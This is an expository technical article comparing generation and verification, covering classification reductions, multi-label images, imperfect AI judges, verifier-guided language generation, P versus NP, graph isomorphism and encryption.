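# Producing an Answer and Checking One: Why Classification and Open-Ended Generation Differ

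## Producing an answer and checking one

A learning system can answer a question itself, which computer scientists call *generation*, or judge an answer someone else has proposed, which they call *verification*. When there are few possible answers and exactly one is right, as in sorting photographs by what they show, a system that can do either task can do the other with almost no extra work. When the answer is an essay, a program or a proof, nobody knows a general way to turn one ability into the other. This difference matters in practice because people now rely on checking answers they don't write themselves. Engineers use automatic graders to train language models and to pick the best of many sampled answers. Some researchers hope to supervise very capable systems by judging their outputs.

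Labelling a photograph of an animal "cat" or "dog" takes nearly the same work as checking someone else's label, because both require recognising the animal. The labeller then writes down one word, while the checker sees whether the given word fits. Anyone who can label the photograph can therefore check a label by comparing it with their own. The ability to check is also enough to produce a label, since a checker can test "cat" and answer "dog" if "cat" fails.

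Suppose a writer has to summarise a forty-page report in 200 words. The writer reads the report, decides what matters and puts that into sentences. A checker also reads the report, but then looks for the passage that supports each claim in the summary and considers whether anything important is missing. Having already written a good summary helps the checker only a little, because two good summaries of the same report may not share a sentence, so a difference between them doesn't show that either is bad. Even a checker who could judge any summary perfectly would still need a way to produce one. Testing every possible sequence of words wouldn't work, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰⁰ different sequences of 200 words.

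### The basic terms

The photograph and the report are *inputs*, written x; the label and the summary are *outputs*, written y. Each photograph has one correct label, and the *ground truth* is the function h that gives it, so h(x) is "cat" if the photograph shows a cat. Summaries have no such function, because the same x can have many good summaries. A function Q(x, y), called a *quality oracle*, takes its place and returns the true quality of y as an output for x. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) uses one to study hidden signals in machine-written text. Its Q takes values between 0 and 1, like a grade, and two essays on the same topic can earn the same grade without one being a rewording of the other.

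In its yes/no form, Q(x, y) is 1 if y is valid for x and 0 if it is not. A(x) is the set of all valid outputs for x. For a photograph, A(x) contains only h(x), so the ground truth is a special case of the quality oracle. Some papers swap these values. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, define an "error oracle" that returns 0 for a valid output and 1 for an invalid one. They call a task classification when every input has exactly one valid output, and generation when every input has many.

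The number of possible outputs also matters. A *classification task* has few possible outputs and exactly one correct output for each input. A *generative task* has a very large set of possible outputs, usually with several valid ones for each input. The question "Which two primes, smaller one first, multiply to this 600-digit number?" falls between the two, because it has one right answer but far too many candidates to try.

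In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that solves a problem correctly in a single step, however hard the problem is. A *generation oracle* takes x and returns some member of A(x). A *verification oracle*, which is the same as the yes/no quality oracle, takes x and y and returns 1 if y belongs to A(x), and 0 otherwise. There is only one possible verification oracle for a given A, because A(x) determines the correct output for every pair. There can be very many generation oracles, each returning a different good summary. This is one reason we learn so little about the other candidates from a generator's output.

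A *reduction* is a procedure that solves one task efficiently by calling a solver for another. Checking whether "cat" is correct, and answering "dog" if it isn't, is a reduction from generation to verification that takes one call. Two tasks are equivalent when each can be reduced to the other.

The word "efficiently" matters here because, with unlimited time, anyone who had a verification oracle could run through the 10⁸⁰⁰ word sequences and stop at the first good summary. Theorists often measure computation by the size of a Boolean circuit, meaning the number of elementary logic gates in it. Up to a slowly growing factor, this equals the running time of the algorithm that the circuit carries out. The usual convention counts a procedure as efficient if this size grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length n. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024)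 instead fixes a size bound S(n) and considers what circuits within that bound can do, because its main theorem compares a party of size S(n) with one of size √S(n), which the polynomial convention would not distinguish. Either convention is enough to distinguish one call from 10⁸⁰⁰ calls.

### Tasks that resemble verification

People sometimes disagree about whether checking an answer is easier than producing one because they use "checking" for different tasks. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines a separate oracle for each of four tasks: generation, verification, discrimination and answer matching. Density evaluation, which comes from the theory of probability distributions, is a fifth task.

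| Task | What the solver receives | What it returns | With the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | x | some valid y | Write a good summary |
| Verification | x and one y | valid or not valid | Say whether this summary is good |
| Discrimination | x and a list with one valid output on it | the valid output | Pick the good summary out of four |
| Answer matching | x, y and a valid reference output | equivalent or not | Say whether this summary amounts to the same as the editor's |
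| Density evaluation | y, and often x | the probability of y | Say how likely a certain writer was to write exactly this text |

*Discrimination* means choosing the right answer from a list guaranteed to contain one, as in a multiple-choice exam. A verification oracle can do this by checking the options one by one until one passes. With four options this takes at most three calls, because if three fail, the fourth must be right. A discriminator cannot be used to verify an answer, because it relies on the guarantee. If its list holds a single bad summary, it can only return that summary. Adding a second summary that is known to be bad does not help, because if the summary being checked is also bad, the list breaks the guarantee and the definition does not specify what the discriminator returns.

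The same guarantee allows shortcuts in practice. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone, without the question. It reached 83% accuracy on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and where guessing gives 10%. Right and wrong options evidently differ in ways that have little to do with the question, and learning to spot those differences doesn't enable a model to tell whether an arbitrary answer is correct.

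A verification question offers one candidate answer, which may be wrong. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) contrasts the generation question "What is the capital of France?" with the verification question "Is Paris the capital of France?" The paper also compares recognition to picking a name from a list, which is strictly discrimination, but it tests models on yes/no questions, with right and wrong candidates weighted equally. The equal weighting matters because if nine out of ten candidates were right, a model that agreed with everything would score 90%. The choice of wrong candidates matters too, since "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London". A verification score therefore applies only to the set of candidates tested, whereas a verification oracle has to be right about every y.

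In *answer matching*, the grader has a reference answer and so doesn't need to be able to solve the question. Often the grader only has to convert units or recognise a paraphrase. Chandak and colleagues found that language models grade much more like people when they have a reference than when they judge without one. For the photograph, the reference is the true label, so matching is the same as verification. Matching differs from verification for the summary, because a good summary that chooses different details from the editor's will fail to match. Chandak and colleagues list summarisation, translation, theorem proving and coding among the tasks that the method does not straightforwardly fit.

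Matching an answer against a reference can even be harder than verifying it directly. Suppose the question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a closed loop. A grader can verify an answer by looking for a loop. Matching requires the grader to decide whether the answer and the reference have the same structure once the points are renamed, which is considerably more work. Matching would also reject every correct network whose structure differs from the reference.

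*Density evaluation* means computing how probable an output is. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguished a *generator*, a circuit that turns random bits into samples from a distribution, from an *evaluator*, a circuit that takes a string and returns its probability. It found distributions that are easy to sample but hard to evaluate, and Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* found others that are easy to evaluate but hard to sample. An evaluator measures an output's probability rather than its quality, so this distinction differs from the one between generation and verification, though the two are similar. For example, a writer who chooses evenly among a thousand excellent summaries gives each a probability of one in a thousand, while another writer may produce the same poor summary half the time.

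Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, points out that autoregressive models, which build a text one piece at a time, can both generate samples and compute their probabilities. Generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators, can only generate samples. An autoregressive language model can therefore compute how probable a summary is under its own distribution, but this does not make it a reliable checker of whether the summary is accurate.

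### Oracles and judges

A quality oracle is right by definition, and nobody has one for summaries. People use *judges* instead, which may be human graders, reward models (networks that learn to predict human ratings), language models with a grading prompt, or test suites for programs. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues assumes a quality oracle, but in their experiments they replaced it with reward models and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They called these "imperfect proxies" and had GPT-4, a different model, rate the results in case their method had merely adapted to the proxies' faults.

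Two numbers describe a yes/no judge. The true positive rate τ is the share of valid outputs that it accepts, and the false positive rate f is the share of invalid outputs that it accepts. An oracle has τ = 1 and f = 0. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses these rates to work out what a judge lets through. If a share p of a generator's outputs is correct, the judge accepts a share

s = τp + f(1 − p)

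of all outputs, and only the part τp is both accepted and correct. Take a judge with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and a hard question with p = 0.1. Then τp = 0.09 and f(1 − p) = 0.09, so half of what the judge accepts is wrong, although it errs on only one output in ten. Asking again brings limited relief, because an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again, and tends to fool other judges too.

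*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how a verifier's errors affect the score of a model with about a billion parameters on a test of school mathematics problems. The model answered each problem 32 times, and a verifier chose one of the answers. With a perfect verifier the score was 77.2%, the share of problems where at least one of the 32 answers was right. When the experimenters flipped 10% of the verdicts, the score fell to 53.1%, and with 30% flipped it fell to 28.7%. That was worse than using no verifier and taking the most common answer, which scored 45.5%. A verifier that looked only at the format of the answer scored 21.3%, about the same as taking a single answer.

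A language model can judge answers consistently and still judge them badly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 541,000 judgments by 21 language models. Models that were highly consistent from run to run often had severe position bias, meaning that they favored an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt. Raw agreement rates also overstated the models' skill by 33 to 41 percentage points, compared with a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. However, the preference for longer answers, prominent in reports from 2023, was close to zero in all 21 models.

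Test suites for programs resemble oracles more closely, but they try only some inputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passes a benchmark's whole suite but fails on another valid input. Even so, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines that use language models as judges either treat the verdicts as ground truth or correct them with rules of thumb. A theorem about Q does not apply directly to such a pipeline until someone accounts for the judge's errors.

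### What "decoupled" means

An appendix to the NeurIPS 2025 version of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* claims that generation and verification coincide for classification but differ for other tasks. The paper's main theorem concerns watermarks and defences for classifiers, and its definitions rely on a ground truth h. In the appendix, Głuch and colleagues consider replacing h with a quality oracle Q to cover generative tasks. In an earlier conference poster, *Unified Taxonomy in AI Safety*, Głuch, Nagarajan and Turan had already named "verification vs. generation" as a key challenge for that extension.

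The appendix calls producing an answer and checking one equivalent for classification, where the space of possible outputs is small. For generative tasks it calls them "decoupled", explaining that "there is no clear formal reduction from one task to the other". This means that nobody has a general method for converting one into the other, though such a method may still be possible.

The distinction between producing an answer and checking one also does not rank the two tasks by difficulty, though readers may think it does because the rule of thumb that checking is easier is so familiar. Zhang and colleagues rely on that rule when they argue that a model able to write high-quality outputs should also be able to rate them. Głuch and colleagues constructed a task for which generation is easy and verification is hard. Chandak and colleagues also hold that which is harder depends on the task.

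Producing an answer and checking one can also both be easy. "Name an odd number" has infinitely many good answers. A child can give one, and anyone can check any other by looking at its last digit. The check is easy because a simple rule separates odd numbers from even ones, but someone can name an odd number without knowing that rule. Another question with just as many good answers may have no such rule.

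## Why the two tasks coincide for classification

Classification needs no simple rule of that kind, because the two conversions sketched for the photograph (comparing labels and trying them in turn) work however complicated the difference between cats and dogs is. Let k be the number of labels and h the ground truth. A *classifier* c returns one label c(x) for each input x. A checker v takes an input x and a candidate label y, and accepts or rejects y.

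### The two reductions

We can turn a classifier c into a checker by computing c(x) and accepting y exactly when y = c(x). This takes one call and one comparison. If c is always right, then c(x) = h(x), the only correct label, so the checker is right to accept y when it equals c(x) and to reject it otherwise. Rejecting every other label is right only because there is a single correct one. If "cat" and "pet" were both correct, the procedure would reject one of them. The procedure doesn't depend on the number of possible labels, so it works just as well when the answer is the two prime factors of a 600-digit number.

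A checker v becomes a classifier if we try the k labels one after another and return the first that v accepts. If v is always right, it rejects every label except h(x), so the search ends at h(x) after at most k calls. This direction doesn't require a unique correct label, because a classifier can return any correct one. It requires only that the list contain a correct label and be short enough to search. Factoring the 600-digit number fails the last condition because there are too many candidates to try, although a checker only has to test that two factors are prime and multiply them.

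Each premise therefore supports one direction, and the literature tends to mention only one premise. Głuch and colleagues cite the small output space, which is the premise for getting a classifier from a checker. Gluch and colleagues define classification by its single valid answer, which is enough only for getting a checker from a classifier, since their definition doesn't limit the number of outputs. The difference causes no problem in the earlier paper's main theorem, where the only labels are 0 and 1 and both premises hold.

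Chandak and colleagues give both reductions for question answering. They refine the first by replacing the checker's literal comparison with answer matching, because one answer can have several equivalent forms, such as "1/2" and "0.5". The same problem occurs with image labels when a list contains both "laptop" and "notebook computer".

The second reduction also limits how fast checking can be. If the fastest correct classifier takes T steps on the hardest inputs, a correct checker must take at least roughly T/k steps, since otherwise calling it k times, once per label, would give a faster classifier. With ten labels, checking can be at most about ten times faster than labelling.

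### Solvers that make mistakes

Real classifiers and checkers make errors, so it matters how much error each reduction passes on. Suppose k = 10 and a classifier errs on 5% of inputs. We measure the checker on random pairs, each a typical input with a label chosen uniformly at random from the ten.

If the classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the checker built from it wrongly accepts "dog" and wrongly rejects "cat", but correctly rejects the other eight labels. The checker therefore errs on at most 2 of the 10 candidates for each input that the classifier gets wrong, and on none for the rest. Since the classifier's error rate is 5%, the checker's error on random pairs is at most 5% × 2/10 = 1%. For a classifier with error rate ε and k labels, the bound is 2ε/k.

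That 1% is less impressive than it sounds, because nine in ten random candidates are wrong and a checker that rejected everything would err on only 10% of pairs. If half the candidates were correct and half were random wrong labels, the classifier-based checker would err on about 2.8% of them. This checker is right about all ten labels whenever the classifier is right, so its error can't exceed 5% unless the choice of candidates favours inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

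Now suppose a checker errs on 1% of random pairs. It gives ten verdicts per input, so it makes 0.1 errors per input on average. The search can fail only on an input with at least one wrong verdict, and at most 10% of inputs have one. The share reaches 10% when no input has more than one error. In general, a checker with error rate δ that gives k verdicts per input yields a classifier that errs on at most kδ of inputs.

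Machine learning has long used this reduction under the name *one-against-all*, with a separate yes/no predictor for each label. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) describes how to tighten the bound. If the checker wrongly rejects the true label and makes no other error, no label is left and a random guess is right one time in ten. If it wrongly accepts one extra label, two are left and a random choice between them is right half the time. Because wrong rejections cause more mistakes, training the predictors to accept more readily improves the bound from (k − 1)δ to roughly kδ/2, or from 9% to about 5% in the example.

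These are worst cases, and the actual error can be lower, as converting a classifier to a checker and back shows. The 5% classifier gave a checker with 1% error, and the simple bound allows a classifier built from that checker to have up to 10% error. But this checker accepts only c(x), so the search always returns c(x), which reproduces the original classifier and its 5% error.

The bound kδ becomes uninformative when k is very large. If each input has one correct label, a checker that rejects everything errs on one pair in k, so kδ is 100%, as it should be for a checker that provides no information. With ten labels, its error rate is 10%, which testing on random pairs would reveal. With 10⁸⁰⁰ possible texts and one correct text for each input, its error rate is 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, too low for any test on random pairs to distinguish it from a perfect checker. Yet a search that relied on it would never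 find an answer.

### Checking the classifier's own answers

A checker built by comparison accepts y whenever y = c(x). Given the classifier's own output, it compares c(x) with itself, so it always accepts. If the classifier has a 5% error rate, its accepted answers are still only 95% accurate, the same as before the check. The checker catches none of the classifier's errors, even though its own error rate on random pairs is only 1%. Half of that 1% comes from accepting the classifier's wrong answers. Two tasks can therefore be equivalent even when checking a solver's answers this way provides no new information about whether they are correct.

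The same checker can still catch another classifier's mistakes. It rejects a wrong label from a second classifier unless the first classifier has made the same mistake. When each input has only one correct label, two classifiers that disagree cannot both be right, and some defences for classifiers use this fact.

Computer scientists studied self-checking earlier, in work on faulty software. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* presents Manuel Blum's definition of a *program checker*, which must pass a correct program on every input and must, with very high probability, flag any input on which the program's output is wrong. Comparing the output with a second run of the same program would fail the second condition. The lecture's example is a program that multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers, A and B, and returns a table S. The checker picks a random list r of n numbers and computes Sr and A(Br). The two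 results agree if S is the true product and almost always differ if it isn't. The checker multiplies a table by a list three times, which takes about 3n² elementary multiplications, whereas Strassen's fast method for the full product takes time proportional to about n^2.81.

Blum and Kannan also required checkers to be fast, a condition that *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) adopts and explains. A checker that runs faster than any correct program for the task must work differently from all of them, so it can't recompute the answer. With few labels, the T/k limit leaves little room for such a shortcut. Blum's checkers can also run the program on other inputs and look for inconsistencies among its answers.

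A language model's check of its own answer is somewhere between a comparison and an independent check. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it. A pure comparison checker would have accepted all its own errors, so these models showed a weaker form of the same failure to detect them.

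*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives more direct evidence against pure comparison. For 1,929 questions, the experimenters showed a model wrong answers it hadn't produced. Some were plausible, some were clearly wrong and some belonged to a different question. A checker that only compared each answer with its own would treat all three kinds alike, since they all differ from its own. The model changed 75% of the plausible answers, 93% of the clearly wrong ones and 99% of the unrelated ones. It could also detect some of its own errors, though it leaned strongly towards "yes" when judging its own answers.

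### Several correct tags

Image labelling is the textbook example of classification, but many photographs have more than one correct label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, a standard test with 1,000 classes and one label per image since 2012, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found several valid labels for 33.3% of the images and none for 3.8%, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. One image labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone.

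How often an image has more than one correct label depends partly on the instructions to annotators. Earlier relabelling efforts found multiple labels on 11% to 22% of images. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but annotators added more labels the longer they looked, so the team settled on asking only for objects that stand out at first viewing.

On such images, a perfect classifier no longer gives a perfect checker. If the classifier outputs "computer mouse", the comparison rejects "desk", which is also correct. The problem is worse for labels that describe activities. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) reports new annotations for 25,200 images with a vocabulary of 504 verbs, and the median image had four valid verbs. A checker that compares candidates with only one of the four wrongly rejects the other three. It errs on just 0.6% of the 504 candidates,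 but on three quarters of the correct ones.

Benchmark scores have the same defect, since benchmarks usually compare a model's answer with one stored label. When Volkov and colleagues counted any valid label as correct, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Part of that gain came from replacing wrong labels rather than adding missing ones. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained only 0.05 points.

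A checker can be used to classify an image by testing each label until one passes. This still works when an image has several valid labels, because the search can stop at any of them. It fails on the 3.8% of images with no valid label, where the checker rejects all 1,000 classes. That result at least shows that no label fits, whereas a classifier forced to choose a label returns a wrong one.

There are two ways to restore uniqueness. Volkov and colleagues cut out 38,628 image regions that each contain exactly one annotated object, so that a single-label test makes sense again. The other way is to ask for the complete set of valid tags, which is unique for each image. But 1,000 tags can form about 10³⁰¹ different sets, so this restores the first premise but breaks the second. With a checker for single tags, 1,000 calls are still enough to assemble the set, but this method doesn't work with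 a checker that only accepts or rejects whole sets.

### Millions of labels

Suppose an online shop has to match a customer's photograph to one of a million products. There is one right product, so one call to a classifier is still enough to check a proposed match. Using a checker to find the product may take a million calls, or about 17 minutes per photograph if each call takes a thousandth of a second. Accuracy is a worse problem, because even the improved bound kδ/2 guarantees nothing unless the checker errs on fewer than two pairs in a million.

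The search is slow because each rejection eliminates only one product. A question that splits the remaining products in half eliminates far more, and 20 such questions are enough for a million products. *Error-Correcting Tournaments* (2009) presents a method of this kind, the *filter tree*, which takes a number of steps proportional to log k. Its excess error (the error above the lowest achievable) is at most log k times the average excess error of its yes/no predictors. For a million products, if the predictors' average excess error is 0.1%, the classifier's is at most about 2%. However, the shop has to train predictors for these new questions, because a checker that can only answer "Is it this product?" doesn't supply them.

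### Labels on which experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree even though only one can be right. One ImageNet photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues settled which snake it was by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Both reductions hold here because exactly one label is correct, but it is difficult to find out how often a classifier or checker errs.

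The two tasks can differ when experts' disagreement cannot be resolved and an answer is judged by how many experts share it. Suppose that of ten doctors reading a scan, four diagnose A, three B and three C. The best classifier answers A, and agrees with a randomly chosen doctor 40% of the time. The best yes/no checker rejects all three diagnoses, because most of the doctors disagree with each one. A search that uses this checker finds no acceptable label and has to guess among the three, which lowers agreement to 33%. Beygelzimer and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that one-against-all is *inconsistent*, meaning that the best possible checkers need not yield the best possible classifier.

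The other reduction also loses accuracy. A checker that accepts only candidates matching A will accept A, even though six doctors disagree with that label. Averaged over the three labels, its verdicts conflict with a random doctor's 40% of the time, compared with 33% for the checker that rejects everything.

Beygelzimer and colleagues fix the search by having the checker estimate each label's probability and choosing the label with the highest estimate. With accurate estimates of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the search returns A. They prove that if the average squared error of the estimates exceeds its minimum by r, the classifier's error exceeds its own minimum by at most √(2kr). In the doctors' case, the search can start to go wrong when the estimates for A and B are both 0.35. Each is then off by 0.05, so r is about 0.0017. Choosing B over A lowers agreement by ten percentage points, which equals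 the bound.

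## How the tasks separate when there are many possible answers

The photographs with several correct tags and the shop with a million products each break one of the two conditions that make labelling and checking equivalent. Each condition can hold or fail, so there are four kinds of task. In the table, a *producer* is any solver that returns one valid output for each input.

| | One valid output | Several valid outputs |
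|---|---|---|
| Few possible outputs | A producer gives a checker, and a checker gives a producer (naming the animal in a photograph) | A checker gives a producer, but a producer doesn't give a checker (naming any object in a photograph) |
| Many possible outputs | A producer gives a checker, but a checker gives a producer only through a long search (finding the two prime factors of a number) | Neither gives the other in general (writing a summary) |

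Comparing labels wrongly rejects "desk" for the photograph of a computer mouse, and no other procedure that only calls the producer can avoid such mistakes. A producer that always answers "mouse" is right whether or not the picture also shows a desk, so its answers don't show whether "desk" is valid. A producer that chose at random among all the valid tags would eventually output "desk", which would show that the tag is valid. But if a report has 10¹⁰⁰ good summaries, a producer choosing among them at random will practically never output the one under review.

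In the other direction, if a checker accepts exactly one of k outputs and provides no other information about which one, any search has to try about half of them on average. Both arguments are proofs, but they apply to procedures that use only the solver's inputs and outputs. A particular task may have structure that a cleverer procedure can use, and for most natural tasks nobody can prove that no such procedure exists.

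### The cost of guessing and checking

Anyone with a checker can guess outputs at random until one passes. If S is the set of possible outputs and A(x) is the set of valid ones, a guess passes with probability |A(x)|/|S|, so the expected number of guesses is |S|/|A(x)|. For "Name an odd number", this ratio is 2. Chandak and colleagues use the ratio to explain why producing a valid output gets easier as the share of valid outputs grows.

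Guessing and checking can be practical even when valid outputs are fairly rare. About one in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime, and computers can test for primality quickly, so random guessing finds a prime after about 690 tries on average. According to *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), it is an open problem whether any method can always produce a prime of a given length in polynomial time, rather than just on average.

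Having many valid outputs doesn't make one easy to guess if they are a tiny share of the total. If 10⁵⁰⁰ of the 10⁸⁰⁰ possible word sequences were good summaries, guessing one would still take around 10³⁰⁰ tries. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn a long string of bits into a shorter one, depend on a similar rarity of *collisions*, pairs of different inputs with the same output. A function from 257 bits to 256 bits has twice as many inputs as outputs, so it must have a vast number of collisions. Checking a claimed collision takes only two evaluations of the function, but finding one by guessing pairs takes around 10⁷⁷ tries, and a smarter search that remembers earlier results still takes around 10³⁸. Yu and colleagues prove that if some hash function resists every efficient search for collisions, there are sets whose members are easy to recognise but which no efficient generator can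 produce.

A language model guesses far better than chance. If a fraction p of its outputs is valid, a perfect checker finds a valid one after 1/p samples on average, or 100 samples when 1% are valid.

### Easy to check, hard to produce

Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8051 is quick, but finding the two factors from 8051 takes longer. Someone who tries 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn succeeds at 83, the twenty-third prime. Writing 8051 as 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) is a shortcut, but this method is quick only when the factors are close together. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor every product of two primes in polynomial time.

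A task of this kind can also have several right answers. One example is finding a *Hamiltonian cycle*, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. With 20 points there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, while checking a proposed route only requires confirming that its 20 connections exist and that it visits all 20 points. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding such a route that works on every network.

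The best-known open question about this gap, P versus NP, concerns yes/no questions such as whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. *P* is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. *NP* is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For the network, the proof is the route. A "no" may lack such a proof, since listing a few routes that fail doesn't rule out the rest. Every question in P is also in NP, because an algorithm can work out the answer without the proof. The open question is whether NP also contains questions that are not in P.

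P and NP contain yes/no questions, but the answers are enough to construct a route. Given a network that has a Hamiltonian cycle, an algorithm can remove each connection in turn, ask whether the network still has such a cycle, and put the connection back if it doesn't. After one question per connection, only a Hamiltonian cycle remains. If P = NP, each question can be answered quickly, and a similar method quickly produces valid outputs for any task with short outputs and a fast checker. P ≠ NP means that at least one such task has valid outputs that are hard to produce but easy to check.

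The Hamiltonian cycle question is *NP-hard*, meaning a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP. Since it also belongs to NP, it is *NP-complete*. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. In December 2026, Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported two proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but P versus NP is still open.

The belief that checking is easier than producing draws heavily on P versus NP, which concerns only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check once someone supplies a proof. If P ≠ NP were proved, the result would show that producing is sometimes harder than checking for these questions, but it would not apply to other tasks. It would also concern the worst inputs, so typical inputs could still be easy to solve.

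### Guiding a language model with a checker

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how many calls to a language model it takes to get a valid text when a checker judges what the model writes. Each call returns the next token, a small piece of text. A valid text satisfies a given constraint and is one that the model could write.

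The first theorem uses strings of D zeros and ones that must contain an even number of ones. The model chooses the first D − 1 digits at random, then adds a last digit that makes the number of ones odd, unless the first D − 1 digits match a secret string, in which case it makes the number even. The model can therefore generate only one string that meets the constraint, and nothing about the secret can be learned from the model's behaviour until someone tries the secret string itself. The theorem gives 2^(D − 1) as a lower bound on the expected number of calls. That is too high, because a search in random order finds the secret after about half that many calls on average, but for D = 41 that is still about 550 billion.

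In the second theorem, which involves no secret, the model can write any string of zeros and ones, and the constraint is a knapsack problem. The string must select numbers from a list that add up to a target. If the numbers are 14, 25, 37, 41 and 58 and the target is 95, the answer is 37 + 58, which the model would write as 00101. Anyone can check an answer by adding, but finding one is NP-hard in general, so a polynomial-time producer for this task would prove that P = NP.

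A checker can help much more if it can judge unfinished text. A *process verifier* accepts the beginning of a text if some continuation would make it valid. Suppose the only valid output is a row of 20 zeros and the model chooses each digit, 0 or 1, at random. Generating whole strings before checking them takes an average of 2²⁰ × 20 calls to the model, or about 21 million. With a process verifier, the procedure can redraw each wrong digit immediately, so it needs an average of two calls per digit, or 40 in total.

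However, a perfect process verifier can be as hard to build as a producer. In the knapsack task, judging an empty string means deciding whether any selection reaches the target, which is already NP-hard. A process verifier also doesn't always help. In the secret-string task, every unfinished string can be continued to have an even number of ones. A process verifier as Botta and colleagues define it considers only the constraint, so it accepts all of these strings and provides no information about the secret.

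In practice, researchers train approximate process verifiers. Botta and colleagues trained a small language model on sequences of 32 matching brackets. They also trained a one-layer verifier to recognise beginnings that contained a mistake. When the verifier rejected a beginning, the procedure erased the last four symbols and rewrote them, up to four times per sequence. On 10,000 prompts unlike the training data, this reduced the average number of mistakes from 462 to 200. When the model already avoided its least likely symbols, the reduction was smaller, from 240 to 179.

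They also tested the method on CodeLlama, a seven-billion-parameter programming model, by having it write test cases for a Python function. The share of requested test cases that were correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. With a verifier that returned random scores, it was 66.3%. This is weaker evidence than the bracket experiment because the baseline's standard error over five runs was 4.2 percentage points, almost as large as the gain.

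An approximate process verifier can also do more damage in longer texts. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of entering a dead end that the verifier misses, only about 5% of texts with 300 steps avoid one. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* for the more demanding goal of producing valid texts in the right proportions. In their example, a text may contain the letters a and b but not c, and the verifier slightly overrates every partial text that ends in a. A 10% overestimate raises the share of a's from 50% to about 52%. Every text is still valid, but the resulting mixture becomes easier to tell from the intended one as the texts get longer.

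Their remedy is an algorithm called VGB, which sometimes deletes the latest piece of text instead of adding another. It uses the model's probabilities and the verifier's ratings to set the probability of each move, so it can still undo a bad step that looked good at first. They prove that for a broad class of verifier errors, VGB's accuracy doesn't decline as texts get longer.

### Easy to produce, hard to check

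Two networks are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. It is easy to produce two networks that are not isomorphic, for example by giving them different numbers of connections. Checking whether an arbitrary pair is isomorphic is harder, because two networks can match on every simple count and still not be isomorphic.

Nobody has proved that this check is NP-hard, although Chandak and colleagues call it that when they use this example. The isomorphism problem is one of the few that have neither a known polynomial-time algorithm nor a proof of NP-completeness (Grochow and Urisman, 2026, *Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism*). *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) gives the fastest general method found so far. It takes n^O(log n) time for n points, which grows faster than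 any polynomial but far more slowly than the number of possible renamings. For 1,000 points, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while there are more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ renamings. If the check were NP-hard, this method would lead to comparably fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which few experts expect. Someone might even find a better algorithm that makes the check easy.

Public-key encryption is an example where checking is hard, and its security depends on that difficulty. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. To encrypt a bit b, which is 0 or 1, the sender draws some random bits r, called *coins*, and computes a ciphertext Enc(b, r). Without the coins there would be only two possible ciphertexts, and an eavesdropper could compute both and compare them with the one sent. The encryption is secure if no efficient algorithm without the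 private key can guess b from the ciphertext noticeably more than half the time.

Now let the task be to output two encryptions of the same bit under a given public key. A producer chooses b, draws coins r and s, and outputs Enc(b, r) and Enc(b, s). An efficient checker that could judge any pair of ciphertexts would break the encryption:

1. Take a ciphertext c that hides an unknown bit.
2. Encrypt 0 with fresh coins to get d, and run the checker on c and d.
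3. If the checker accepts, c hides 0, and if it rejects, c hides 1.

So if the encryption is secure, no such checker exists. Secure encryption also rules out a checker that correctly judges just 60% of pairs in which each ciphertext hides a random bit. With such a checker, an attacker could encrypt a random bit in step 2 instead of 0, infer the bit in c from the verdict, and be right 60% of the time. So the difficulty extends beyond a few unusual pairs.

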